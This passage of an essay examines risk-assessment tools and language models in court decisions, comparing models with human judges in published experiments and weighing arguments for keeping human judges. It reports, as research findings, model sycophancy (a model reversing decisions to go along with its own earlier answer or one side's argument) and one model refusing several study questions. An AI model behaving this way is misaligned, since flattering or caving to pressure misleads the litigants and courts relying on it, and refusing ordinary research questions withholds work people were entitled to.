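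The Utah judges did not see people in a courtroom, so their disagreements with the PSA cannot be explained by what they saw there, which is a reason judges often give for departing from a score. They may still have learned something from the files. Among people whose cases were decided without the PSA but for whom it would have favoured release, 9.8% of those the judge released were rearrested within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. The judges may have picked out riskier people, but cash bail may also have affected how those people behaved, and Imai and colleagues warn against treating the raw rates as a measure of good judgement.

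Their main proposal is a "triage score" that would try to estimate how bail changes a person's risk of rearrest, rather than the risk itself. Some people will be rearrested whether or not they get cash bail, while others will be rearrested only if they don't. A risk score rates both groups as dangerous, although bail helps only with the second. Bail makes things worse for a third group, perhaps because someone who can't pay loses a job. A triage score is much harder to build than a risk score, since nobody ever sees the same person both with and without bail.

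### Who overrides well

Sentencing judges have more reasons to depart from a score than bail judges do. In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk tool meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, and Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges used it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges in the study often overrode the tool. Age, marital status and employment all predicted a more lenient sentence than the tool recommended, and Black defendants tended to get a longer one.

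These departures need different explanations. A judge who spares a young offender may accept the forecast but think that youth makes him less to blame. The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to explain by such an aim. Unrecorded facts could account for some of the gap, but bias is an obvious possible cause. In a simulation, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had strictly followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have been in prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. The estimate of reoffending is uncertain because the simulation did not correct for selective labels.

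Angelova and colleagues tested bail judges' overrides more directly. They compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone could not affect the result. About one in ten of the 62 judges did better than the tool. The researchers also trained a program to predict each judge's decisions. Adding facts from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, improved its predictions for the successful judges and worsened them for the others, which suggests that the successful judges used those facts more consistently. But only about six judges were successful, too few to support general advice on how to override well.

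Studies of whole court systems are more hopeful, but their evidence is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, in which the use of risk tools was associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). If 40% of defendants were jailed before the tools were introduced, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower that to about 30%. But Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and rated the strength of the evidence as low.

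Around the time Dane County adopted the PSA, it also shortened the wait for a first hearing, sent more text reminders about court dates and replaced some arrests with citations. A researcher who simply compared outcomes before and after would have attributed the effects of the reminders to the score. The randomised trial, in which the same reforms applied to both groups, found no effect from the score.

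### Do judges defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving due weight to other evidence. Judges badly prone to it should agree with a recommendation much more often when they see it. In both trials, seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points. Judges who saw the recommendations still rejected about a quarter of them in Wisconsin and half in Utah. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports that New York City judges do not follow their assessment's recommendations and are not consistent across races. In Virginia, the tool's influence shrank over time. In one laboratory experiment, lay people changed their forecasts in 7% of cases after seeing a machine's advice.

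So the field evidence points more towards judges using the advice too little than too much. That conclusion is too strong for Dane County, where the score may not have deserved more trust than judges gave it.

A low average can also hide deference in particular cases. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. "Well, I think it's a close call," the commissioner said, and chose the signature bond, to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Using a score to break a tie is reasonable if the score is informative, but it gives the score the most weight in cases where the judge has the least other evidence to weigh against it.

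### The Horizon convictions

Courts have been much less sceptical of computers that appear to report facts than of risk scores, which are openly forecasts. From 1999 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, in its branches across the United Kingdom. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who was pregnant, of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. In many cases no money was missing, and faults in the software had produced the shortfall.

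English law had made these cases easier to bring. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, partly because it was a nuisance in routine cases such as those that relied on breath-test machines. Courts then presumed, under common law, that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A sub-postmaster could rebut this presumption by pointing to faults, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of those faults and did not disclose them properly.

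In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Acts of the Westminster and Scottish parliaments quashed most of the rest in 2024. But the presumption was still part of English law in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether and how to change it.

Horizon is an imperfect example of automation bias, because the judges were applying a legal rule and the prosecutor was withholding evidence that would have displaced it. But the rule wrote the same tendency into law, since it required courts to accept the computer's output first and ask for other evidence afterwards. It also put the burden of finding errors on the defendant, who was the person least able to do so. A defendant who disputes a risk score with undisclosed weights is in a similar position, although he can check the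 criminal record used to calculate it.

### Judges who consult chatbots

Much less is known about judges who take advice from language models. Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeal judge, has done so publicly. In a 2024 insurance case he considered whether fitting an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". After many hours with dictionaries he put the question to chatbots, and he described the experiment in a separate opinion. The chatbots' answers could not have changed the result. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, nonetheless see a danger in the method, because a chat window shows one answer at a time and so hides how much the answer might vary if the judge asked again or used another model. In a later case Newsom collected several answers from several models, which partly addresses that objection.

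The essay predicts that judges will turn to chatbots mostly in hard cases, where they feel least sure and the models are most likely to fail. This is a hypothesis, with Newsom's trampoline case as one example. The worry that a single answer could act as an anchor has firmer support. Nielsen and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced sentences at least as much as precedent did. A chatbot's suggested sentence might well do the same, and it would look less arbitrary.

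An ethnographic study of a court in Shenzhen, China, by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li found that judges reached a decision first and then prompted a language model to justify it. The judges were hardly deferring to the model, but they could easily overlook errors in its reasoning because it always argued for the outcome they had chosen. They also lost a check on their own thinking, since a judge who has to write out her reasons sometimes discovers that they don't justify her decision.

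### Better overrides

An override should rest on information the tool lacks. The sheriff who releases Shaw because of his hospital letter has such information, while a sheriff who overrides the tool out of dislike for an out-of-state address is probably adding noise. As with broken legs, both decisions feel equally well founded at the time. Courts could help judges tell them apart by giving them two things they mostly lack.

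In the Wisconsin hearings where commissioners saw the PSA printout, they released 162 people against its recommendation. A court could give each commissioner feedback on how many of those people came back to court, but it could not do the same for the 70 people given cash bail against the recommendation. A judge who learns only about releases that went wrong may become harsher without becoming more accurate. Feedback reports therefore need to include the releases that went well and compare the judge's results with those of colleagues who hear similar cases.

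The other is a record of the judge's reason for each override, made at the time. Researchers would then not have to guess at the reasons from case reports, and after a few hundred cases a court could check whether people released for a given reason returned to court more often. A reason that keeps proving right could become an input to the tool. Scottish sheriffs already have to explain a refusal of bail, but only to justify that decision to the accused, and nobody tallies the explanations. The Shenzhen habit would make such a record unreliable, so the judge would have to write down her reason before asking any software to word it.

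## Can a language model decide a case as well as a judge?

The judges in Shenzhen chose the outcome and left the wording to a language model, but a court could also leave the outcome to the model. To test how well that might work, researchers have given language models the same case papers that real judges read in earlier experiments. They can change one detail at a time and compare how it affects the judges and the model.

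### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked American federal judges to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. The case was a real one from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but the researchers wrote fictitious briefs about a single question of law (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, and whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Each judge saw one of the four combinations and spent 55 minutes on it.

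The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and questions of policy but did not mention what the defendant was like.

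Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, as was also true of students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked. They call it a formalist judge, meaning one that decides by the stated rules and precedents alone.

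There is less evidence about the judges than about the model. Posner and Saran count 31 judges, or about 16 for each defendant, so the margin of error on the 45-point difference is roughly plus or minus 30 points. Researchers can run GPT-4o as often as they like, but extra runs only give a more precise measure of how it decides this one appeal.

### Kansas or Nebraska

Klerman and Spamann (2022) ran a larger experiment on a more technical question. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, they gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. In a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5.

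American courts sometimes have to apply the law of another state, and here the judges had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The people in the accident all came from one of those states, and the accident happened in the other. Klerman and Spamann varied where the court sat, where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy. Wyoming courts follow a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota courts follow a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which on the usual reading was the home state of the people in the accident.

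*Silicon Formalism* counts an answer as correct if it matches the state that the relevant test points to. By that measure, GPT-5 was correct 100% of the time and the judges 52% of the time.

The judges may not have been guessing, even though a coin toss between the two possible answers would have done about as well. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog Conflict of Laws, Klerman and Spamann report that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to choose the accident state anyway. If 60% of the judges in each court chose the accident state, 60% would be right in Wyoming and 40% in South Dakota, or 50% overall, although many of them would have been following the same traditional principle.

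Posner and Saran count a departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that it may not be lawless. Under South Dakota's test, a judge must weigh a dispute's connections to each state, and a judge who gives more weight to the place of the accident is arguably using the discretion the test allows. This defence is not available in Wyoming, because the rule there gives judges nothing to weigh.

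The task was also very narrow. The facts were settled, the legal question had two possible answers, and federal judges often give questions like it to law clerks to research. Klerman and Spamann published their paper years before GPT-5 came out, so the answers may have been in the model's training data.

*Silicon Formalism* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors either, though some other models did. It ends by asking whether such models are becoming better or worse than human judges. Posner and Saran had already suggested in *Judge AI* that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disagreements about what judges are for. In a 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students are rigid formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also argued that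 models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges.

Posner's question matters most if judges depart from the rules to be fair. The war-crimes experiment suggests that they might, although an unsympathetic defendant could reasonably call the same behaviour bias. The car accident experiment gives less support, because Klerman and Spamann found no sign that sympathy affected the decisions. They found only some tendency to favour the plaintiff, whether or not the plaintiff was more sympathetic. Judges who got Wyoming's rule wrong did so for no apparent reason, so it is hard to see their mistakes as wise.

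### The law or justice, but not both

Aristotle wanted a judge to follow the law in ordinary cases and correct it in cases that the lawmaker had not foreseen. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested whether language models can do both. They ran six experiments using short invented cases in which a rule led to one result and the circumstances favoured another. They collected about 50,000 decisions from lay people, legal professionals including judges, and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

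The people balanced the rule against the circumstances. The models largely ignored justice when the researchers told them to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by what was just. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. They became somewhat less rigid when the researchers mentioned sympathy for a party in the prompt or asked them to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained far more rigid than people.

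So the formalism that Posner and Saran found was not unique to GPT-4o, but it may be due in large part to the instructions. The same model would probably convict Aristotle's man with the ring if told to apply the law and acquit him if told to do justice. Whoever writes the instructions therefore decides in advance how far equity can override the law in every case, whereas courts now decide this case by case. Newer models may balance law and equity more easily, and testing them with Katz and Zamir's method would show whether they do.

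### When one side has the better advocate

A judge has to be open to the advocates' arguments, but if the better advocate always wins, the merits of the case have no effect on the outcome. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how far the quality of advocacy affects a model's decisions. They chose 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges had split on each appeal, which suggests that competent lawyers could reasonably decide it either way.

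Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments between them. Suttle and Lillis then gave 20 set-ups, made from large and small models with more or less reasoning switched on, the facts of a case and one argument for each side. They assigned the advocates to the sides at random, so over many trials each advocate had equally good cases. They measured persuadability as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

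where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials that each of two advocates won, and n is the number of trials between them. If both win half the time, p is 0. If one wins 75% of the time, p is 0.25, and if one always wins, p is 0.5.

Across about 24,000 trials, the advocate's skill influenced decisions in every set-up. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the model that decided. The figure was about 66% to 79% for the large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) and about 90% for one version of DeepSeek 3.1.

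A low score is not necessarily good. GPT-5-nano on its minimal reasoning setting had the lowest score, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. The swap gives a court no legal reason to change its decision, and a coin toss would change it in 50% of trials. This model was hard to persuade mainly because it could hardly tell a good argument from a bad one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on this check, but it still changed its decision in 11% of trials.

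The researchers also gave each model an argument for only one side, roughly as happens when a debtor doesn't respond to a claim. They first asked the model to decide without any argument, then gave it an argument for the side it had decided against. The large commercial models changed their decision in 7% to 19% of trials, while Qwen3-32B, an open model that a court could run on its own computers, did so in 93% with reasoning enabled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials, but in 55% when the conversation also included its own first answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user. A litigant who could reply to a draft decision might therefore do better than one who argued just as well beforehand.

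Some of this influence is legitimate, since a stronger argument should have a better chance in a close case. In trials between two copies of the same advocate, the copy that had seen the arguments from the real appeal won more often in all eight match-ups, though the gaps were small, so legal substance accounts for at least part of the effect. No human judges decided on the same arguments, so the experiment cannot show whether models are easier to sway than judges. GPT-4o was the weakest advocate and GPT-5.1 the strongest, and switching to a newer model costs a litigant far less than switching to a better barrister.

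### What counts as reasonable

Many legal standards depend on what is reasonable, which is supposed to be based at least partly on what ordinary people think. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models from six companies for numbers in 25 situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people estimated the reasonable amount and the rest estimated the ideal one. Each model answered every question 20 times.

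The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones. The researchers found no significant difference on construction delays or on how many inappropriate comments a worker should put up with before reporting a colleague. But the spread of answers differed on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers clustered more tightly. Most models gave the landlord exactly 24 hours. At least half of the models' answers gave exactly $50 as a reasonable price for a permit to demonstrate in a park, whereas people's answers were typically $75 away from the human median.

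On some questions the middle answer (the median) also moved, often in favour of the government or a company.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
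| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues describe the models as leaning towards governments and corporations. This may be partly because the models draw on more law. American immigration law sets a removal period of 90 days, and several states require a landlord to give 24 hours' notice. A model that uses these figures replaces a standard with a rule from elsewhere. The rule may be a sensible starting point, but it is a poor answer if the tenant works nights or a pipe has burst. No familiar statute explains the figure for car safety.

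However, the models disagreed more than people did about immigrant detention and about how inaccurate a used car's odometer could reasonably be. Their overall pattern of answers was slightly closer to that of men, white people, people over 45 and graduates than to that of everyone else. The models also had to give a number without any reasoning, so the experiment measured their first answers. The questions included almost no context, whereas a court would give a model far more information.

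### Victims, employers and doctors

Even if sympathy hardly affects a model's decisions, other irrelevant cues might. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models' answers with published results for people. The models were ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study is small, with at most ten valid runs for each version of a story, but it covers cues that matter in court.

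People tend to rate a victim's character more highly just because something bad happened to her. In one story, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. The breakage raised people's ratings of the student by about half a point on a nine-point scale, and raised language models' ratings by 0.5 (DeepSeek) to 1.9 points (Gemini). A judge who made the same mistake might think an injured witness was more truthful than she was.

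In a discrimination claim, models awarded about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, compared with about three times in human cases. DeepSeek gave a doctor who stole from patients a sentence about a year longer than it gave a receptionist who did the same, but the other models that answered showed only small differences. An expert witness's university affected the models much less than it affects people.

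Liu also reports that no model marked down a victim of sexual assault for having first consented to intimacy, whereas people do. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because two of the models rated the woman at the maximum of nine even when no assault took place, so the rating could not rise when one did. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer several of the questions.

In the same study, models were not always consistent. Across runs, Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and ChatGPT 5 Thinking's ranged from $8 million to $35 million. Models seem to be most consistent when choosing between two outcomes and less so when picking an amount from an open range.

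Sentencing may be an exception, perhaps because a sentence has narrower limits than damages. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

### Facts that somebody else has found

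In all these experiments, somebody had established the facts before the model saw the case. Paar (2026) argues that fact-finding takes social skills that AI systems lack, and that this is one reason they cannot take over the role of a judge. The experiments do not test this argument, because no model had to decide which driver was lying or notice that neither side had called the obvious witness.

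Even the summaries that researchers prepare depend on a judge's selection of facts. Suttle and Lillis took their American summaries from an existing dataset and made the English and Irish ones the same way, by having o1, an older OpenAI model, summarise the published opinions in each case. Judges choose which facts to put in an opinion after deciding what matters, so they had already done much of the work of separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. If a judge left out a detail as irrelevant, no advocate or model in the experiment could have argued that it was decisive.

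The problem is smaller for appeals, since an appeal court usually accepts the facts that the lower court found. The war-crimes experiment is therefore a fairly realistic test of one part of an appeal judge's work, but a much less realistic test of a sheriff's. The separated parents, for example, disagree about the facts that a researcher would put in the first paragraph of a summary.

A better test would give the model the raw material of a trial: transcripts, exhibits, and witnesses who sometimes lie. It would also let the model ask questions. Researchers could invent cases in which they know what happened and put the same witnesses before judges and models. They could then measure accuracy by comparing each one's findings of fact with the known facts, which do not depend on anyone's view of the law.

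### Who writes the answer key?

Questions of law are harder to mark. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* used the retired judges' average sentence as its benchmark, which is reasonable when nobody knows the correct sentence. But if judges as a group are too harsh on some kind of offender, an equally harsh model will look accurate and a more lenient one will look wrong. An average also doesn't show why an unusual case should get an unusual sentence.

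Suttle and Lillis avoided the problem by choosing cases with no agreed answer, so they could measure influence but not accuracy. A model's training data cannot supply the missing answer either. Some judges hope to make fewer subjective choices by using models as evidence of what legal words ordinarily mean. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reply that working out ordinary meaning still requires discretionary decisions, because somebody has to choose the model, the question and how much context to include.

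The correct answer to a legal question can also change. Before the appeal in the Walls case, an examiner would have marked the summary sheriff's lower figure for expenses as wrong, but after the appeal it was right. A formalist model would have scored full marks both before and after the appeal, but it would have done nothing to bring about the change.

### The same mistake in every court

The summary sheriff in the Walls case awarded less than the full £386.60, which gave the creditor a reason to appeal, and the appeal led the court to correct the law. If he had awarded the full amount, the creditor would have had no reason to appeal, and the debtor, who had not answered the claim, probably would not have appealed either. A model that followed the precedent in every court would therefore probably have drawn no appeals. If 5,000 such debtors a year had each paid £87.75 too much, the overpayments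 would have totalled almost £440,000 a year.

A shared mistake is harder to find because it produces no conflicting decisions. Suppose ten sheriffs each hear 100 similar claims, and each has an independent 10% chance of misreading the relevant rule. On average, 100 of the 1,000 claims go wrong. There is a 65% chance that at least one sheriff misreads the rule, and if so, some of her colleagues will almost certainly have read it correctly. Litigants will notice the conflict, as they did when sheriffs disagreed about proof of postal service before the Bell ruling, and somebody will appeal.

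If one model replaces the ten sheriffs and also has a 10% chance of misreading the rule, the average is still 100 wrong decisions, but there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of 1,000. If the model does misread the rule, its decisions all agree, so nothing looks wrong. A copy of the model hearing an appeal would probably make the same mistake.

Courts could try to restore some disagreement by using models from different companies. The findings of Patel and colleagues suggest that this may not help much, since models from six companies gave nearly the same answer to some questions. On other questions, the answer depends on which company's model is used. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable deal, when the other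 party could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended a breach 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Lawyers and economists have argued about this question for decades. The models were giving advice, not judgments, but a court that used one of them might adopt its position on this question without intending to.

Shared mistakes are easier to correct than scattered ones once somebody finds them. A programmer can fix the instructions for every court on the same day, whereas correcting ten sheriffs who each have a different bad habit takes ten separate appeals. Whether this advantage is enough depends on how quickly somebody finds the error. A court could look for such errors by having judges decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers, then examining the disagreements.

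### What consistency and low cost are worth

Despite these risks, the benefits could be large. One Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%, so they cannot have been applying the same standard. If a model treated all applicants alike, their chances would no longer depend on which judge they drew. Even if the model made somewhat worse decisions on average, it might be fairer to the applicants who would have drawn the strictest judge. In experiments, recent models were far more consistent than judges on questions with two possible answers and settled facts, but Gemini's damages awards varied by a factor of 16.

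The cost of a decision could also fall a great deal. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), who sell an AI arbitration service called Arbitrus, claim in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* that it cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000 and performs as well as human arbitrators. The price claim is easy to believe, but the performance claim needs independent testing. Much of the expense of litigation also comes from gathering evidence and paying lawyers, and a cheaper decision-maker removes only some of that.

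Low cost matters most to people who now get no decision because their claim is worth less than it would cost to bring. They may not have the option of a careful judge with enough time for the case, so a model that applies a clear rule to agreed documents could be a real improvement, provided that it does not rely on fabricated citations and that the losing party can take the case to a person.

Close cases are different. In his lecture, Posner said of evenly balanced decisions, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Suttle and Lillis's results suggest an inexpensive way to find such cases. A court could run the model twice, with the parties' arguments in opposite orders, and send the case to a judge if the answers differed. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, about one in nine of their experimental trials would have gone to a judge. The check would miss any mistake the model makes in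 both orders.

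## Does justice require a human judge even if a machine is accurate?

Posner wants a human to decide evenly balanced cases, although a coin would be right just as often. His preference does not depend on accuracy, and neither do several other arguments for human judges. To test these arguments, suppose a court has a machine that gets cases right as often as its sheriffs do.

### What equal accuracy would mean

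Equal accuracy between a program and a judge is hard to define for a criminal sentence, though easy for a forecast. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a test that would work for any question of law or discretion, named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. In one version, a program and ten ordinary judges decide the same ten cases and write opinions. A panel of retired judges reads the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because a court would be replacing average ones.

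Volokh chose persuasion as the test because lawyers often disagree about which answer is correct, and one lawyer may think several answers are defensible. The panel has to agree with the program's result, not just admire its argument. He thinks that if the panel's members keep agreeing with the results, they can hardly call the program a bad judge.

In this test, two contestants could reach opposite results in the same case and each persuade a reader who saw only one opinion, so the panel would need to read opposing opinions side by side. A program built to persuade might also win over the panel with weak arguments. Volokh expects retired judges to resist this after decades of listening to advocates, but that is only a prediction. The arguments below assume that a machine has passed an improved version of the test.

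### Someone to answer for the order

A court order lets the state take someone's money, home or liberty by force. Whoever orders force should have to justify it, and should have something to lose by misusing it. A machine has nothing to lose, so a person should make the order.

But a person can be accountable for a decision without making it. Volokh compares adopting an AI judge to promoting a junior lawyer at a law firm. The partners check every draft until they trust her, and then make her a partner. A senior judge who approved a program, published its test results and could switch it off would be accountable for its orders in much the same way. Individual judges are also less accountable than the argument implies. In Scotland, a litigant generally cannot sue a sheriff over a wrong decision, and the First Minister cannot remove her for an honest mistake.

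This reply works only if somebody has that power and accepts the blame. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office, Fujitsu and the courts each had part of the responsibility, and innocent people waited years for anyone to accept it. In his speech *AI and Civil Justice*, Lord Briggs (2026), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, points out that judges take an oath and lawyers work under professional rules. The main AI platforms belong to a few companies, mostly American, that owe no duty of loyalty to the United Kingdom. Volokh himself warns that tampering with a program that decides thousands of cases would be far more profitable than bribing one judge, and that the company behind the program might be a litigant. The argument strongly supports having a named official who can inspect and stop the program, but it gives less support to having a judge in every case.

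### The reasons that moved the decision

A court owes the losing party the reasons that led to its decision. A language model reaches an outcome through calculations that nobody can read as reasons, and the opinion it writes may support that outcome without explaining how the model reached it. So even an excellent opinion from a machine may not give the losing party the reasons it is owed. Sharp (2025) raises a similar concern in *Speech by the President of the King’s Bench Division* that opaque "black box" processes could undermine the values that make law legitimate.

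Volokh concedes that a program's stated reasons may not match the actual causes of its decision. He replies that people often can't tell why they reached a judgment either. The war-crimes and dice experiments support this reply, since few participants acknowledged what had influenced them.

How much this matters depends on what the reasons are for. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) links rights to an explanation with the value of contesting a decision. An appeal court checks whether the sheriff's stated reasons support her order and does not usually investigate what she was thinking, so a machine's opinion could serve this purpose as well as hers.

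The actual causes of a decision still matter when they are bad. A judge who takes a bribe wrongs the losing party, even if every reason in the written opinion is sound. A machine has no career to advance, but it might respond to a defendant's race. Volokh notes that testers can give a program the same case twice with only the race changed, which they cannot reliably do with a judge. Such tests find only the bad causes that testers think to check for.

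One of Volokh's designs comes closer to sincerity than he claims. The program writes the best opinion it can for each possible result, estimates how persuasive each opinion would be, and issues the one with the highest score. The quality of the arguments would then determine the outcome, as long as the estimates depend on the arguments and not on a confident style.

### A hearing before someone who understands

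Fuller, who imagined the truck in the park, also thought that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes in how the parties take part. They present evidence and reasoned arguments, and the judge has to respond to them. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that a hearing shows people respect by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. If only someone who understands what a party stands to lose can show that respect, and a machine does not understand this, then a hearing before a machine does not show it. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, likewise says that AI cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

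Empathy can help a judge notice relevant facts, but if the machine is equally accurate, that benefit is already accounted for. Being understood by a person may still have value, whether or not it affects the result. Volokh thinks litigants need compassionate judgments more than compassionate judges, so he would ask the panel which decisions are the most compassionate. Real courts also often fall short of the ideal of a judge who understands the litigant. The Israeli parole boards spent about six minutes on each prisoner, and the Utah judges decided on release without a hearing.

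Defenders of the argument can answer that those courts should hold better hearings. They can also point out that most people would value even a perfectly worded apology from a company's software less than one from the person who did the harm. A man who is losing his freedom or his children may reasonably want another person to listen first, even if it changes nothing, but a company that buys unpaid debts has no such need.

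### Mercy and doubt

A merciful judge gives an offender a lighter sentence than he deserves, although she could have imposed the full one. Mercy has a moral value of its own only if the person showing it feels drawn both to punish fully and to be lenient. A machine can issue a shorter sentence, but it does not feel drawn either way. A court without human judges would therefore lose the moral value of mercy, even if its sentences were the same length.

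The legal historian James Whitman argues that the rule of reasonable doubt began partly as reassurance for Christian jurors, who feared for their souls if they convicted an innocent man. On this view, a conviction should weigh on somebody's conscience, and a program that calculates a 97% probability of guilt is not troubled by the 3% chance that the defendant is innocent.

An offender might reply that six months less in prison is worth the same to him whoever grants it. Mercy that depends on a judge's feelings also tends to go to people she finds sympathetic, and an offender in the next courtroom might see it as arbitrary variation in sentencing. Mercy doesn't have to come from a judge either. In the United Kingdom the government holds the power to pardon, so a person could still show mercy after a machine had passed sentence.

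The argument about doubt is harder to answer this way. If nobody has to be sure of a man's guilt before he goes to prison, a community can punish him without any member taking responsibility for believing that he did it.

### Law that changes

Courts sometimes have to depart from old rulings because conditions change and some rulings turn out to be unjust. A machine that learns from past rulings tends to repeat them. Courts therefore need human judges to keep the law developing.

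The most famous example is a Scottish case. In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a Paisley café, apparently from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract to sue under. In 1929 the Court of Session rejected similar claims about mice in ginger beer bottles, and a program that followed the nearest precedent would have ruled against her. The House of Lords decided in 1932, by three votes to two, that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care.

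A language model can draft an argument for changing the law instead of following the nearest precedent, and a court could instruct it to consider such an argument. Most cases also don't develop the law, and a human appeal court could handle those that do. But that court would need suitable appeals, and the Walls case reached an appeal court because a summary sheriff had disagreed with a precedent. The court would also need experienced judges, and Briggs asks how judges would develop their skills, or even keep them, if they mostly reviewed a machine's drafts.

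The House of Lords was choosing a rule for millions of people. Its split vote suggests that accuracy alone could not settle the choice, so someone needs the authority to make it.

### Who may hand judging to machines?

Replacing judges with machines would change who exercises public power, so the people who live under that power and pay for the courts should decide whether to do it. Lawyers and judges know how courts work, but they have no mandate to decide for everyone else. Briggs concludes that the choice is a "democratic question" and belongs to the public.

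Briggs's conclusion is about who should decide, so it does not rule out machine judges. He guesses that the average taxpayer would accept a robot's decision about a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human if the case threatened their liberty, home, access to their children or financial survival. He thinks the line between these kinds of case is hard to define and may move. He also doubts that a litigant is really getting a human judge if the judge only approves a machine's plan and reviews its draft. He openly wants to keep human judges useful, and urges them to identify the human qualities that the public should pay for.

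Volokh agrees that public authority is needed. He thinks that AI judges in the United States would generally require constitutional amendments, and that a change this large should have the support of more than a bare majority.

A vote would not answer the other objections, though. If a fair trial is a right, as it is under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, voters could not make cheap machine trials fair by choosing them for other people. The public may also never get a clear choice, because courts could adopt machines to save money before anybody votes on it. Wiggin's *AI and justice from a tsunami of claims to robot judges* reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), said "basic economics will dictate" that machines inform or direct routine decisions.

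### Compared with what?

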